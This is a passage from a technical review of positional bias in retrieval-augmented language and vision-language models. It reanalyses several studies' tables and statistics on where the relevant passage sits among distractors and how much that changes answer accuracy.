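|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 3.08 |
| 15 | 10.8 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 3.47 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 3.74 |

The index rises at every step for every model, but the text next to the published table gives different figures. In the text, MiniCPM's index rises from 0.018 to 0.060 and GPT-4o's from 0.028 to 0.082, and none of the eight start and end values given there matches the table. The table is more likely to be right, because its values for k = 3 agree with the accuracies measured separately by slot.

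The logarithmic fit has the same problem. Yao and colleagues fit

PSI = α ln(k) + β

and report α = 0.035, β = 0.010 and R² = 0.986 for Llama-3.2, where R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. An ordinary least-squares fit to the tabulated values gives α = 0.047, β = −0.020 and R² = 0.96. In practical terms, each doubling of k adds about 3.3 points to the index, not 2.4. They also put the slopes of all four models between 0.030 and 0.040. Refitting gives 0.038 for MiniCPM, 0.061 for Qwen2-VL, 0.047 for Llama-3.2 and 0.022 for GPT-4o, so only MiniCPM's is in that range. The preprint of *Who is in the Spotlight* from May 2025 has the same tables and the same mismatches, which the authors did not correct before the paper appeared at the EMNLP conference that November.

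### Why noise makes the index grow

More generally, a best-minus-worst index can be above zero even when position has no effect. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50 percent in every slot. A finite test might still give 49.2, 50.1 and 51.0 percent for three slots, making the index 1.8 points instead of zero. As with the best and worst of repeated shuffles, this gap usually widens as the number of slots grows.

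Engineers have long used tables of this expected gap to monitor factory processes. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* gives it as 1.693 standard deviations for three measurements and 3.735 for 20, assuming independent errors with the same normal distribution. The last column of the table above lists these values. Pure noise would therefore more than double the index between k = 3 and k = 20. The increase would also be almost perfectly logarithmic. A regression of the five noise values on ln(k) has an R² of 0.997, which is higher than the R² for the real Llama-3.2 values. A good logarithmic fit is therefore not evidence of a law about how models process what they are given.

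Noise probably doesn't explain most of the growth that Yao and colleagues measured. On average, noise cannot add more to the index than it would produce alone. If slot accuracies have a standard deviation of about one point, as in the three-slot experiment, noise adds at most 3.7 points at k = 20. The index rose by 7.9 to 10.5 points for the three open models, so more than half of their growth would be real. It rose by only 4.5 points for GPT-4o, and most of that could be noise.

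This estimate depends on whether one point is the right standard deviation. The reported standard deviations describe variation between repeated runs on the same questions, so they do not show how much the results would change with other questions. Yao and colleagues do not report how many questions they used. Noise alone could produce Llama-3.2's slope only if the standard deviation were about 4.4 points, which would mean fewer than 100 questions.

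Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias when comparing a model's accuracy across groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. The measured gap between the best and worst group was larger than the true gap, and the excess grew with the number of groups, even when the model was equally accurate for everyone. Part of that growth came from the groups getting smaller. A slot experiment can test every slot on all the questions, so only the larger number of comparisons inflates the gap.

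The results from Lum and colleagues also suggest that a bootstrap interval around the index would be unreliable. In a simulation with 100 equally accurate groups, the usual 95 percent bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero in 1,000 trials. Resampling adds more noise to data that are already noisy, and Lum and colleagues had to subtract both sources of noise to get intervals that worked. A simpler solution for slot experiments is to choose the slots before seeing the results. The difference between the first and last slot has no built-in upward bias, because nobody picked those slots for being extreme, and it means the same thing at k = 3 and at k = 20.

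### Irrelevant charts and two attempted remedies

Yao and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL with five items per prompt, starting with only relevant retrieved evidence and gradually replacing it with unrelated material from TextVQA, a dataset about text in photographs. With 80 percent of the evidence replaced, accuracy had fallen by up to 5 percent, and the index had fallen too. They suggest that noise spreads the model's attention more thinly and so weakens its bias toward certain positions.

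If the replaced items helped to answer the question, the experiment removed useful evidence as well as adding distractors, and the lost evidence alone could explain the fall in accuracy. If the replaced items were only on the same topic as the question, the replacements should have been easier to ignore than the originals, so the fall is surprising. In either case, a lower index in a harder condition doesn't mean that the model has become more reliable.

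They also tried two remedies on the same model, a symmetric reordering of the evidence and a prompt intended to equalise positions. Reordering raised average accuracy from 49.21 to 55.35 percent and lowered the index from 0.0324 to 0.0279. The prompt raised accuracy to 53.62 percent and lowered the index to 0.0247. According to the paper, these tests used five items, but both baseline figures match those for three items, and the table gives an index of 0.052 for five. The comparison may therefore mix prompts of different lengths. If every prompt held three items, reordering scored 4 points higher than Qwen2-VL did with the gold item in its best position, which is more than repositioning that item would be expected to achieve.

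### The same passage as text and as an image

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (September 2026) avoided confusing the effect of modality with that of the dataset by giving models the same passage in two forms. They used 170 MS MARCO questions and presented the gold passage either as ordinary text or as an image of that text in black letters on a white background. The gold passage appeared alone or was placed first, in the middle or last among nine text distractors. The question came at the end of the prompt.

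Lee and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. With the gold passage in the middle, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.59 points higher when the passage was an image. They conclude that rendering the gold passage as an image reduces the lost-in-the-middle effect, and suggest using this to direct a model's attention to important passages.

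That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The gold passage was the only image alongside nine text passages, so the model may have used it more because it stood out. A related experiment in the same paper makes this explanation plausible. When Lee and colleagues coloured a whole rendered passage, the models' reliance on it changed little, but colouring only the words that contained the answer changed it much more. Turning a distractor into an image would test the explanation, as would turning all ten passages into images. The method also requires knowing which passage is the gold one, and a system that knew this could drop the others.

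The size of the gain is also uncertain. If the per-question difference in ROUGE-L had a standard deviation of 40 points, the average over 170 questions would have a standard error of about 3 points. ROUGE-L also depends on wording, so an answer can score higher without being more correct, for example by being closer in length to the reference.

Poor legibility is unlikely to be a large factor. Three open models transcribed similar images from two other datasets almost perfectly, with ROUGE-L scores above 98. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) applies a stricter check to each question, counting the evidence as recognised only if the gold answer appears word for word in the model's separate transcript of the image. It also renders the same evidence with letters from about 6 to 24 pixels high. Repeating that experiment with the gold passage at different positions in the prompt would show whether a passage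 that a model can read becomes harder to use in the middle.

Most other comparisons of matched content favour text. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), models were on average 15.2 points more accurate on knowledge questions when the text was supplied as text rather than as an image, and 10.5 points more accurate on tasks that included other images. Running text recognition first did not remove the gap. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tested seven models on seven benchmarks and found that answers often got worse when text became an image. It also warns that artificially rendered text can introduce problems, and Lee and colleagues rendered all their passages this way. *Same Content, Different Answers* gave 15 models the same information as text, as an image or as a mixture, and found inconsistent answers even after allowing for recognition errors. These results are compatible with the gain for Gemini 2.5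 Pro, since an image may be harder to use in general but easier to notice among nine text passages.

Lee and colleagues also tested conflicts between images and text. They gave each model two passages that supported different answers, one as text and one as an image, and both contradicted the answer the model had given from memory. They swapped which passage was the image and which came first, so that neither answer had an advantage from its content. On a dataset called ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the image's answer 63 percentage points more often than the text's when the text came first, and 59 points less often when the image came first. It mostly followed whichever passage came second, and reversing the order changed its choice in 60 percent of cases. Eight of the 13 models switched their overall preference when the order changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image in both orders,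 and LLaVA-v1.6-34B favoured the text in both. Neither passage was a gold item, so the test measures which source a model follows, not how accurate it is.

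## Moving the relevant passage in knowledge-based visual question answering

Yao and colleagues used prompts of three items from general reading tasks, and mostly found that position had a small effect. In *Lost at the End* (June 2026), Liu and colleagues moved the gold passage through prompts like those a working system produces, with a photograph, a question and up to 20 passages from a strong retriever. The effect was much larger and followed a different pattern. With ten passages, all three of their main reader models did best when the gold passage came first, and lost 16 to 26 points when it came last.

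### The gold-position protocol

Liu and colleagues sampled 500 questions each from InfoSeek and Encyclopedic VQA (E-VQA), then dropped four InfoSeek questions that lacked enough distractors. Their retriever, PreFLMR, represents each query and each passage with many vectors instead of one, which lets it match finer details. It searched about 51,000 passages for E-VQA, roughly half as many as for InfoSeek, and returned the 50 best for each question in both datasets.

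The gold item was the highest-ranked passage among these 50 that the dataset labeled "useful". If none of the 50 had that label, the researchers inserted the first useful passage listed in the dataset. They excluded all other passages labeled useful and filled the remaining slots with the highest-ranked passages left. The distractors were therefore passages that a good retriever had ranked near the top for the same photograph and question.

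Each question appeared in three prompts of k passages, with the gold passage in slot 0, slot ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ or slot k − 1. For ten passages, these are slots 0, 4 and 9. The distractors and their relative order stayed the same. When the gold passage leaves slot 0, the top-ranked distractor takes its place, so a drop in accuracy can come from the gold passage's new position, the distractor's new position, or both.

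The readers were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, all open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had to answer in a short phrase of at most 32 tokens, without explanation. They always generated the most probable next token, which removes random variation between runs. Liu and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the differences between slots. They resampled the questions 10,000 times, kept each question's results under all conditions together, and took the range that held the middle 95 percent of the differences.

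### Accuracy as passages are added

With ten InfoSeek passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2 percent of the 496 questions correctly (224) when the gold passage was first, 32.3 percent when it was in the middle and 28.6 percent (142) when it was last.

The table gives accuracy in percent for all six combinations of reader and benchmark. Under each position of the gold passage, the four scores are for 3, 5, 10 and 20 passages.

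| Reader and benchmark | k = 1 | Gold first | Gold in the middle | Gold last | First minus last, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InfoSeek | 54.4 | 48.0 / 47.0 / 45.2 / 43.5 | 40.3 / 37.3 / 32.3 / 26.6 | 41.1 / 34.7 / 28.6 / 26.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, E-VQA | 70.2 | 65.0 / 64.0 / 63.2 / 62.8 | 53.8 / 48.6 / 38.6 / 33.0 | 50.0 / 42.2 / 36.8 / 34.0 | 26.4 |
| InternVL3-8B, InfoSeek | 50.2 | 44.4 / 43.8 / 40.1 / 38.7 | 28.8 / 27.4 / 23.8 / 20.6 | 31.7 / 28.0 / 22.2 / 19.8 | 17.9 |
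| InternVL3-8B, E-VQA | 69.7 | 63.2 / 59.5 / 59.1 / 54.9 | 45.9 / 42.3 / 36.5 / 29.4 | 45.1 / 40.0 / 35.9 / 29.6 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, InfoSeek | 58.7 | 55.0 / 52.2 / 51.6 / 50.4 | 41.5 / 37.1 / 33.9 / 31.9 | 40.7 / 38.9 / 35.5 / 32.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, E-VQA | 72.2 | 67.4 / 66.6 / 65.6 / 66.4 | 52.4 / 49.4 / 44.4 / 40.8 | 53.4 / 50.6 / 47.4 / 46.0 | 18.2 |

These gaps are much larger than noise would explain. The smallest is 16.1 points (interval 12.5 to 20.0), and the largest is 26.4 points (interval 22.2 to 30.6). They also lack the upward bias of a best-minus-worst index, because the researchers chose the first and last slots in advance.

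Distractors lowered scores far less when they came after the gold passage than when they came before it. Increasing the number of passages from one to 20 lowered scores by 6 to 15 points when the gold passage stayed first, and by 26 to 40 points when it stayed last. An experiment that always put the gold passage first would therefore make these readers seem fairly robust to irrelevant text.

The gaps are wider on E-VQA for every reader, but the readers also answer more E-VQA questions correctly when the gold passage comes first. Relative to accuracy with the gold passage first, the loss at k = 10 is 31 to 45 percent on InfoSeek and 28 to 42 percent on E-VQA, so the relative losses are similar on the two benchmarks.

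At k = 3, the three prompts place the relevant passage in every slot. Accuracy fell by 8 to 17 points between slot 0 and slot 1 but changed by less than 4 points, in either direction, between slot 1 and slot 2, so it dropped after the first slot rather than declining steadily. In longer prompts, three slots are too few to distinguish these two patterns.

Behera and colleagues avoided this problem in their text-only experiment by testing all ten slots. When they repeated the procedure with a sham gold document, they found almost no primacy, which suggests that the evidence caused the effect, not the rearranging itself.

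The middle and last slots were about equally bad in every case except Qwen3-VL-8B on E-VQA. With ten passages, that model scored 3.0 points higher with the gold passage last than in the middle (interval 0.2 to 5.8), and with 20 passages it scored 5.2 points higher (2.6 to 8.0). This looks like a lopsided U, since the model still scored about 20 points higher with the gold passage first than last. On text-only questions, the same model scored 3.6 points higher with the passage in the middle than at the end, so the advantage of the last slot over the middle is not a fixed trait of the model. Liu and colleagues leave its cause open.

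### Without the photograph

The first version of *Lost at the End* claimed that images amplify primacy. To measure this, Liu and colleagues gave the same three readers 500 text-only questions from *Lost in the Middle*, with ten documents each. Accuracy was higher with the gold document first than with it last, by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5.2 for InternVL3-8B and 6.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The gaps in the photograph tasks were 2.2 to 4.5 times as large.

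But the two sets of prompts differed in their questions, passages and distractors as well as in the presence of an image. Liu and colleagues had acknowledged this, and for the revised version they added a control that removed the photograph from the InfoSeek and E-VQA prompts but kept the question, the passages and their order. They withdrew the amplification claim. The text-only comparison still shows only that all three models also favour the first document in a different task with different material.

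Removing the photograph is also an imperfect control. It shortens the prompt, by a median of 611 tokens on InfoSeek and 272 on E-VQA, and removes the subject of the question. Without a picture, "Which year was this building constructed?" could refer to any building in the ten passages, and a reader model that has to guess may choose the first. A large gap without the image could therefore come from this guessing, which would matter less with the image present.

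Something similar could happen when the reader has the photograph but doesn't recognise what it shows. Text-only questions usually name their subject, which would help explain why order mattered less in them. An experimenter could check this by naming the building in the question and repeating the three prompts. If the gap shrank, much of the primacy effect would come from the reader failing to recognise the building.

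### The photograph after the passages

In the standard prompt, the passage in slot 0 is nearest the image, which might explain why it is so influential. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek by placing the image after the ten passages. If nearness to the image were the main cause, slot 0's advantage should have shrunk or moved to the last slot.

It did neither. Accuracy was 44.0 percent with the gold passage first, 21.8 percent with it in the middle and 25.4 percent with it last, and the gap between first and last grew slightly, from 16.5 to 18.6 points. The image did have a smaller effect, which was to reverse the order of the middle and last positions. Accuracy with the gold passage in the middle had been 3.6 points higher than with it last, and was now 3.6 points lower (interval 1.4 to 6.1). Accuracy fell at all three positions, though, so the passage next to the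 image did not gain accuracy but lost less than the middle one.

The question stayed in front of the passages, so the passage in slot 0 was still the closest to it. This control therefore rules out the image as the main cause of the gap, but not the question. An easy next test would be to put the question at the end of the prompt, as Lee and colleagues did.

### Slot or similarity?

When the gold passage moves down, the additional errors seem to be mostly answers from the wrong passage. Liu and colleagues checked which passages contained the text of each wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek, about 82 of the 272 wrong answers appeared only in distractors when the gold passage came first, compared with about 200 of 354 when it came last. Wrong answers that appeared only in the gold passage, such as the wrong one of two dates, fell from about 99 to 49.

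Those answers usually matched the distractor the retriever ranked first or second, which is also in slot 0 or 1 in an ordinary prompt. To separate the effect of slot from that of similarity, the researchers kept the gold passage in slot 9 and put the nine distractors in ranked, reversed or random order. The table covers only wrong answers whose text appeared in a distractor but not in the gold passage. Picking a distractor at random would give 11.1 percent in each of the last two columns.

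| Benchmark | Order of distractors | Number of such answers | Matched slot 0 | Matched the most similar distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | Ranked | 199 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| InfoSeek | Reversed | 190 | 38.4% | 3.7% |
| InfoSeek | Random | 208 | 46.6% | 18.8% |
| E-VQA | Ranked | 213 | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| E-VQA | Reversed | 217 | 52.1% | 5.5% |
| E-VQA | Random | 197 | 46.2% | 16.8% |

The reversed order puts the least similar distractor in slot 0 and the most similar in slot 8. On InfoSeek, 73 of the reader's wrong answers matched the distractor in slot 0, and only 7 matched the one in slot 8. If similarity had been the deciding factor, slot 8 should have had more matches than slot 0. E-VQA showed the same pattern, with about 113 matches for slot 0 and 12 for slot 8.

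Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that similarity plays no measurable part. Averaging the reversed and random orders, they find that the reader picked the most similar distractor in 11 percent of cases, the rate expected from chance. But this average hides a difference between the two orders, because the reversed order always puts the most similar distractor in slot 8, from which the reader seldom takes anything.

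The random order is the fairer test because every distractor is equally likely to occupy every slot. On InfoSeek, the reader's answer matched the most similar distractor 39 times in 208, compared with about 23 expected by chance. On E-VQA, it did so 33 times in 197, compared with about 22. Differences this large are unlikely to be accidental, so similarity also affects the answer, though less than slot does.

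The test also covered a narrow range of similarity. Even the "least similar" distractor was among the best matches in a collection of tens of thousands of passages, so the result doesn't show that a passage about orchids in slot 0 would attract as many wrong answers to a question about a railway station.

Stricter text normalisation changed the category of only three of the 962 errors in the main InfoSeek experiment, but a string match cannot prove which passage an answer came from.

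### Attempts to repair the order

If readers rely on the first slot, changing what the retriever delivers might help. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without retraining any model.

The first was maximal marginal relevance, a standard method for making search results less repetitive. It builds the list one passage at a time, choosing the passage d with the highest value of

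λ × relevance of d to the query − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity of d to a passage already chosen.

At λ = 1 the method selects passages by relevance alone, and lower values favour variety. The researchers tried λ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with five and ten passages. The best of the six settings gained 1.0 point, but all six intervals included zero. These results are weak evidence about the effect of position because the method changes which passages are in the prompt and always keeps the top-ranked one first.

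The second attempt used the reordered distractors from the similarity test. On InfoSeek, reversing them raised accuracy by 2.4 points over the ranked order (interval −0.6 to +5.7), and shuffling them lowered it by 0.8 points (−3.4 to +1.8). On E-VQA, reversing lowered accuracy by 3.2 points (−6.6 to 0.0), and shuffling lowered it by 2.6 points (−5.8 to +0.6). The gold passage stayed in the last slot throughout, so reordering the distractors could not improve its position. Cuconasu and colleagues also found no advantage in elaborate reordering over random order in text-only retrieval.

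The third attempt is the most relevant to practice. For the 254 InfoSeek questions whose gold passage was among the retriever's top ten, the researchers compared the ordinary ranking with an oracle reranker that always puts the gold passage first. The ordinary ranking scored 47.6 percent and the oracle 50.8 percent, a gain of 3.1 points (interval −0.4 to +6.7). Putting the gold passage last lowered the score to 42.1 percent, a loss of 5.5 points from the ordinary ranking (interval 1.2 to 9.8).

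Liu and colleagues list the oracle among the remedies that did not help. They also call the test underpowered, which is a better description. The interval includes both no gain and a gain of more than six points. Detecting a true gain of about three points with the usual 80 percent probability would have required about 650 questions with the gold passage in the top ten, or about 1,300 InfoSeek questions in all. They had checked the main slot result on 2,000 questions, so a larger test was feasible.

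The argument is also in tension with the paper's recommendation to train rerankers to put the right passage first, which would be pointless if better ranking did nothing for a fixed reader. The gap between slots is a property of the reader, so a reranker cannot close it, but it can put the gold passage where the reader uses it best. The larger the gap, the more a perfect reranker should gain.

The gain is small partly because a good retriever often ranks the gold passage near the top already, and the oracle changes nothing when that passage is already first. The gap between first and last was also smaller on these 254 questions, at 8.7 points (3.5 to 14.2) compared with 16.5 on the full set. This may be because questions that the retriever handles well are also easier for the reader, or because some of these prompts contained a second useful passage, which the main experiment excluded. If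 the latter is true, the full-set gap overstates how much order matters in a system that uses the retriever's real output.

### Is recall@k the wrong metric?

Recall@k gives full credit for a gold passage anywhere in the top k. Liu and colleagues conclude from the slot results that this metric is the wrong measure for knowledge-based visual question answering, because a gold passage in slot 9 helps much less than one in slot 0.

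Their own baseline strongly supports this argument. With the retriever's ordinary top ten passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 29.8 percent on InfoSeek, although only 51 percent of the prompts contained the labelled gold passage (Recall@10). When every prompt contained the gold passage but always in last place, it scored 28.6 percent. On E-VQA, the same change lowered accuracy from 43.0 to 36.8 percent.

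But recall still limits how much better ranking can help. With the gold passage in every prompt and always first, the InfoSeek score was 45.2 percent, 15.4 points above the ordinary pipeline. The oracle's gain on the 254 questions was eight more correct answers, or 1.6 points on the full set of 496. Most of the remaining 14 points or so would have to come from finding gold passages that the retriever left out of the top ten.

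An engineer who tracked only recall@10 would overlook the slot effect, and one who tracked only whether the first passage is gold would learn little about the misses. A better forecast combines the retriever's ranks with the reader's accuracy in each slot:

expected accuracy = p(missing) × A(no gold) + Σₛ p(s) × A(k,s).

Here p(s) is how often the retriever puts the gold passage in slot s, and p(missing) is how often it does not retrieve it. The forecast assumes that questions with different gold ranks are otherwise alike. The smaller gap on the 254 retrieved questions suggests that they are not, so each term should be estimated from the questions it applies to.

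### Changing the reader instead

Liu and colleagues recommend improving the reader, for example by training it on multi-passage prompts that vary the position of the answer. They did not test this, but Ma and colleagues tested it on text-only models in *Make Position Uninformative*.

Their method puts the gold document in a random slot among 20 and shuffles the distractors. It then trains a small add-on so that the model gives the same answer the original model gave when it read only the gold document. Training used 2,287 examples and took under an hour on one GPU. On 735 test questions, Vicuna-7B's mean accuracy over five slots rose from 52.0 to 60.7 percent, and its accuracy in the worst slot rose from 46.7 to 55.1 percent. When the gold document came first, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, which was within the noise.

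The method also improved both measures for text-only Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so it is a promising candidate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It is not yet known whether the method works when the model must first match a photograph to the right passage.

*When RAG Hurts* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that needs no training. The method asks the question both before and after the retrieved text, then mixes the model's internal attention outputs for the two copies so that the text does not crowd out the image. Across several models, the largest accuracy gains over the ordinary pipeline were 9.2 points on E-VQA and 6.2 points on InfoSeek. These overall gains don't show whether accuracy rose more with the relevant passage in later slots than in the first, but testing the method with the gold-position protocol would.

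### Labels, scoring and scope

For the 142 InfoSeek questions with no gold passage in the top 50, the researchers inserted one that an ordinary system would never have passed to the reader model. Leaving out these questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's InfoSeek accuracy by 3 to 4 points in every slot. But it changed the accuracy gap between the first and last slots by less than 2 points across all six combinations, so the inserted passages don't explain that gap.

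Errors in the benchmarks are harder to remove. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, used a language model to compare the annotated answers with the Wikipedia pages that should support them. In a first pass, they found no support for about 22 percent of InfoSeek's answers and 1 percent of E-VQA's. InfoSeek takes its answers from the database Wikidata but its evidence from Wikipedia, and the two do not always agree. For example, the annotated answer to a question about the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial is "10 foot", which doesn't appear in the memorial's Wikipedia article.

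If a passage labeled as gold lacks the answer, its position can hardly affect the result, so these errors would make the measured gap too small. They probably also contribute to the low InfoSeek scores at k = 1, where the readers received only the gold passage and failed on 41 to 50 percent of the questions.

The same audit classified 47 percent of InfoSeek questions and 59 percent of E-VQA questions as ambiguous. A question about a bird's mating period might accept a season or a month, while the answer key accepts only one. String comparison then marks a sensible answer as wrong, and the error analysis may trace it to the wrong passage. E-VQA has no official scorer, so Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. Two stricter scoring rules led to the same conclusions about all six gaps.

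The readers may have depended more on position because they were told to answer in a few words. The 32-token limit left no room for the long reasoning that accompanied flatter curves in Li and colleagues' text-only tests. All the readers were open models, and each prompt had at most 20 passages and one photograph. Proprietary models that reason at length may well have much smaller gaps.

### Recency inside a document

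*The Cost of Context* (Jung and Wang, May 2026) appears to contradict these findings. It reports that models favour the end of the retrieved text and largely ignore its beginning. Jung and Wang tested two medical-imaging models, MedGemma-4B and CheXagent-8B, on chest X-rays from a public collection. The models had to state the main impressions from an X-ray with the help of written reports from the same collection.

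Jung and Wang measured recency in two ways. They used ROUGE-L to compare the model's output with successive parts of the retrieved text, and found the most overlap near the end. Without retrieved text, the overlap was spread much more evenly. They also divided the text into five segments and grouped the cases by which segment contained the decisive evidence, leaving out cases with evidence in more than one. Accuracy was highest when the evidence was in the last segment. They conclude that many answers are correct only because the model copies from the end of the text and the right diagnosis happens to be there.

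The design is much weaker than the gold-position protocol for this purpose, because it compares different cases instead of moving the evidence for a given X-ray from the first segment to the last. The prompt asked for impressions, and radiology reports usually end with a section called "Impression", so a model that copied from the end may have been copying the most relevant part. Many normal reports also close with a statement that there is no acute disease. A model can often get that right without reading the report, and this alone would raise accuracy for the last segment.

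The two studies also measure different things. Liu and colleagues varied the position of a whole passage among competing passages and scored short factual answers. Jung and Wang looked at where evidence lay within a text and scored free-form medical findings by their overlap with a reference. Both results could be true of the same model, because it could favor the first of ten passages and still make better use of the last sentences within each passage.

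One part of *The Cost of Context* comes closer to comparing slots. In their main X-ray experiments, Jung and Wang supplied five reports and always put the true one third. In the model's final layer, attention from the end of the prompt was heavily skewed towards the fifth report. This is a recency effect between documents, but in attention rather than accuracy, and Xian and colleagues found that the two can diverge sharply. Because the true report never moved, the experiment can't show whether the model would have done better with it in the first slot or the last.

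Liu and colleagues moved only whole passages, so their results do not show whether an answer at the end of the first passage is easier to use than one at its beginning. An experimenter could move the answer sentence to the beginning, middle or end of the gold passage, and place each version in slots 0, 4 and 9 with the same distractors. This would show how the answer's position in the passage relates to the passage's position in the input.

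## Shuffling the output of a real retriever

Liu and colleagues found that moving a single gold passage from first place to last can lower a reader's score by 16 to 26 points. In a working system, the prompt holds whatever the retriever returned, which may include several useful passages or none. Cuconasu and colleagues tested order under these conditions and concluded that it hardly matters, because carefully arranged passages gave no better results than shuffled ones. The conference version of their paper, *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. This finding is the strongest challenge to using tests that move one gold item to predict how a system will behave. But all their models were text-only, so the result may not hold for readers that must also recognise what a photograph shows.

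### The distracting effect

Their argument rests on the measure behind the labels "hard" and "weak", the probability that a model attempts an answer from an irrelevant passage alone. Amiraz and colleagues call it the distracting effect. For a question q and a passage p, with "NO-RESPONSE" as the required output when the passage doesn't contain the answer, it is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

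In one example, the question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distracting passage says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect is 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Still, the models that Amiraz and colleagues tested largely agreed on which passages were more distracting.

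The measure also predicts the harm a distractor does when the gold passage is present. With only the gold passage, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 82.4 percent of one set of questions correctly. Adding a weak distractor lowered this to 80.4 percent, and adding a hard one lowered it to 73.7 percent. Across seven models, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

A model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory, which gives a harmless passage a high score. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question. But their thresholds for hard and weak distractors, 0.8 and 0.2, are the same for every question, so some "hard" distractors may belong to questions that the model can already answer.

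### Moving gold passages and hard distractors

Cuconasu and colleagues first ran a controlled test in which each prompt contained five passages followed by the question. They used 500 questions each from the text collections Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, in percent, for each position of the gold passage.

| Other passages | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
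|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weak distractors | 80.80 | 79.00 | 79.20 | 79.93 | 82.73 |
| Hard distractor in slot 2, three weak | 75.13 | 73.80 | – | 72.40 | 76.73 |
| Hard distractor in slot 4, three weak | 72.87 | 71.53 | 71.60 | 73.20 | – |

The scores in the first row form a shallow U with a spread of 3.7 points. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered the score by about 6 points on average when the hard one was in slot 2, and by about 7 when it was in slot 4.

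They then removed the gold passage and moved a hard distractor among four weak ones. Qwen attempted an answer in 36 to 44 percent of cases when the hard distractor was first or last, and in 28 to 34 percent when it was in between. The first and last positions, which had helped the model use a gold passage, thus also made it more likely to be misled by a distractor.

The last slot was the best place for the gold passage here, whereas the first slot had a strong advantage in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The position of the question may explain part of this difference. Cuconasu and colleagues put the question after the passages, next to slot 4, while Liu and colleagues put it before them, next to slot 0.

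### Five arrangements of the same passages

For the realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues took another 500 questions from each collection and searched about 27 million Wikipedia passages. They gave the models the top five or ten results in five arrangements:

- Retrieval order puts the highest-ranked passage first.
- Inverse order puts it last, next to the question.
- Shuffled order is random.
- Maximum relevance puts the highest-ranked passages in the slots where the gold passage worked best in the controlled test. For Qwen, ranks 1 to 5 go to slots 4, 0, 3, 2 and 1.
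- Minimum distraction puts the highest-ranked passages where a hard distractor did the least harm. For Qwen, ranks 1 to 5 go to slots 2, 1, 3, 0 and 4.

The next table gives accuracy in percent with the top five passages from the paper's strongest pipeline. In this pipeline, BGE retrieved passages by comparing vectors, and a second model, called a reranker, rescored the first 25 results.

| Model | Retrieval order | Inverse | Shuffled | Maximum relevance | Minimum distraction |
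|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.53 | 71.33 | 71.00 | 71.73 | 70.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.80 | 68.00 | 66.73 | 67.33 | 66.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.13 | 69.60 | 69.87 | 69.60 | 69.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.33 | 74.40 | 74.60 | 74.33 | 75.47 |

None of these scores differed significantly from the shuffled one. The results were similar with ten passages and with other retrievers, except that Qwen scored significantly higher with maximum relevance (71.00 percent) than with shuffling (68.87 percent) when given ten passages from BGE without the reranker. One such result among dozens of comparisons could easily be due to chance.

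### Do the effects cancel?

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the small differences to the way retrievers rank passages, which is by how well they seem to match the question. Gold passages and hard distractors both match well, and a stronger retriever finds more of each. With BGE and the reranker, 66 percent of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages, compared with 51 percent for BM25, a keyword search. If the system puts its highest-ranked passage in a favoured slot, that passage is sometimes gold, which raises accuracy, and sometimes a hard distractor, which lowers it, so the average changes little.

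The controlled results allow a rough check of this explanation. Moving the gold passage from slot 2 to slot 4 raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Moving a hard distractor the same way lowered it by about 1.2 points, averaged over the gold slots that the two rows of the table share. For a passage that the system moves from slot 2 to slot 4, the expected change is therefore about

3.5 × P(gold) − 1.2 × P(hard distractor).

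The two terms cancel only if the passage is almost three times as likely to be a hard distractor as a gold passage. That is unlikely near the top of a good ranking, where most passages are relevant. This estimate ignores interactions between passages, and the 1.2-point figure is uncertain, but it suggests that the effects cancel only partly.

The realistic test also suggests that cancellation is partial. Maximum relevance and minimum distraction place the top-ranked passages in nearly opposite slots, so they should score about the same if cancellation is complete. For Qwen, maximum relevance scored higher in seven of eight combinations of retriever and k and tied in the eighth, with an average advantage of 1.2 points. These comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same questions.

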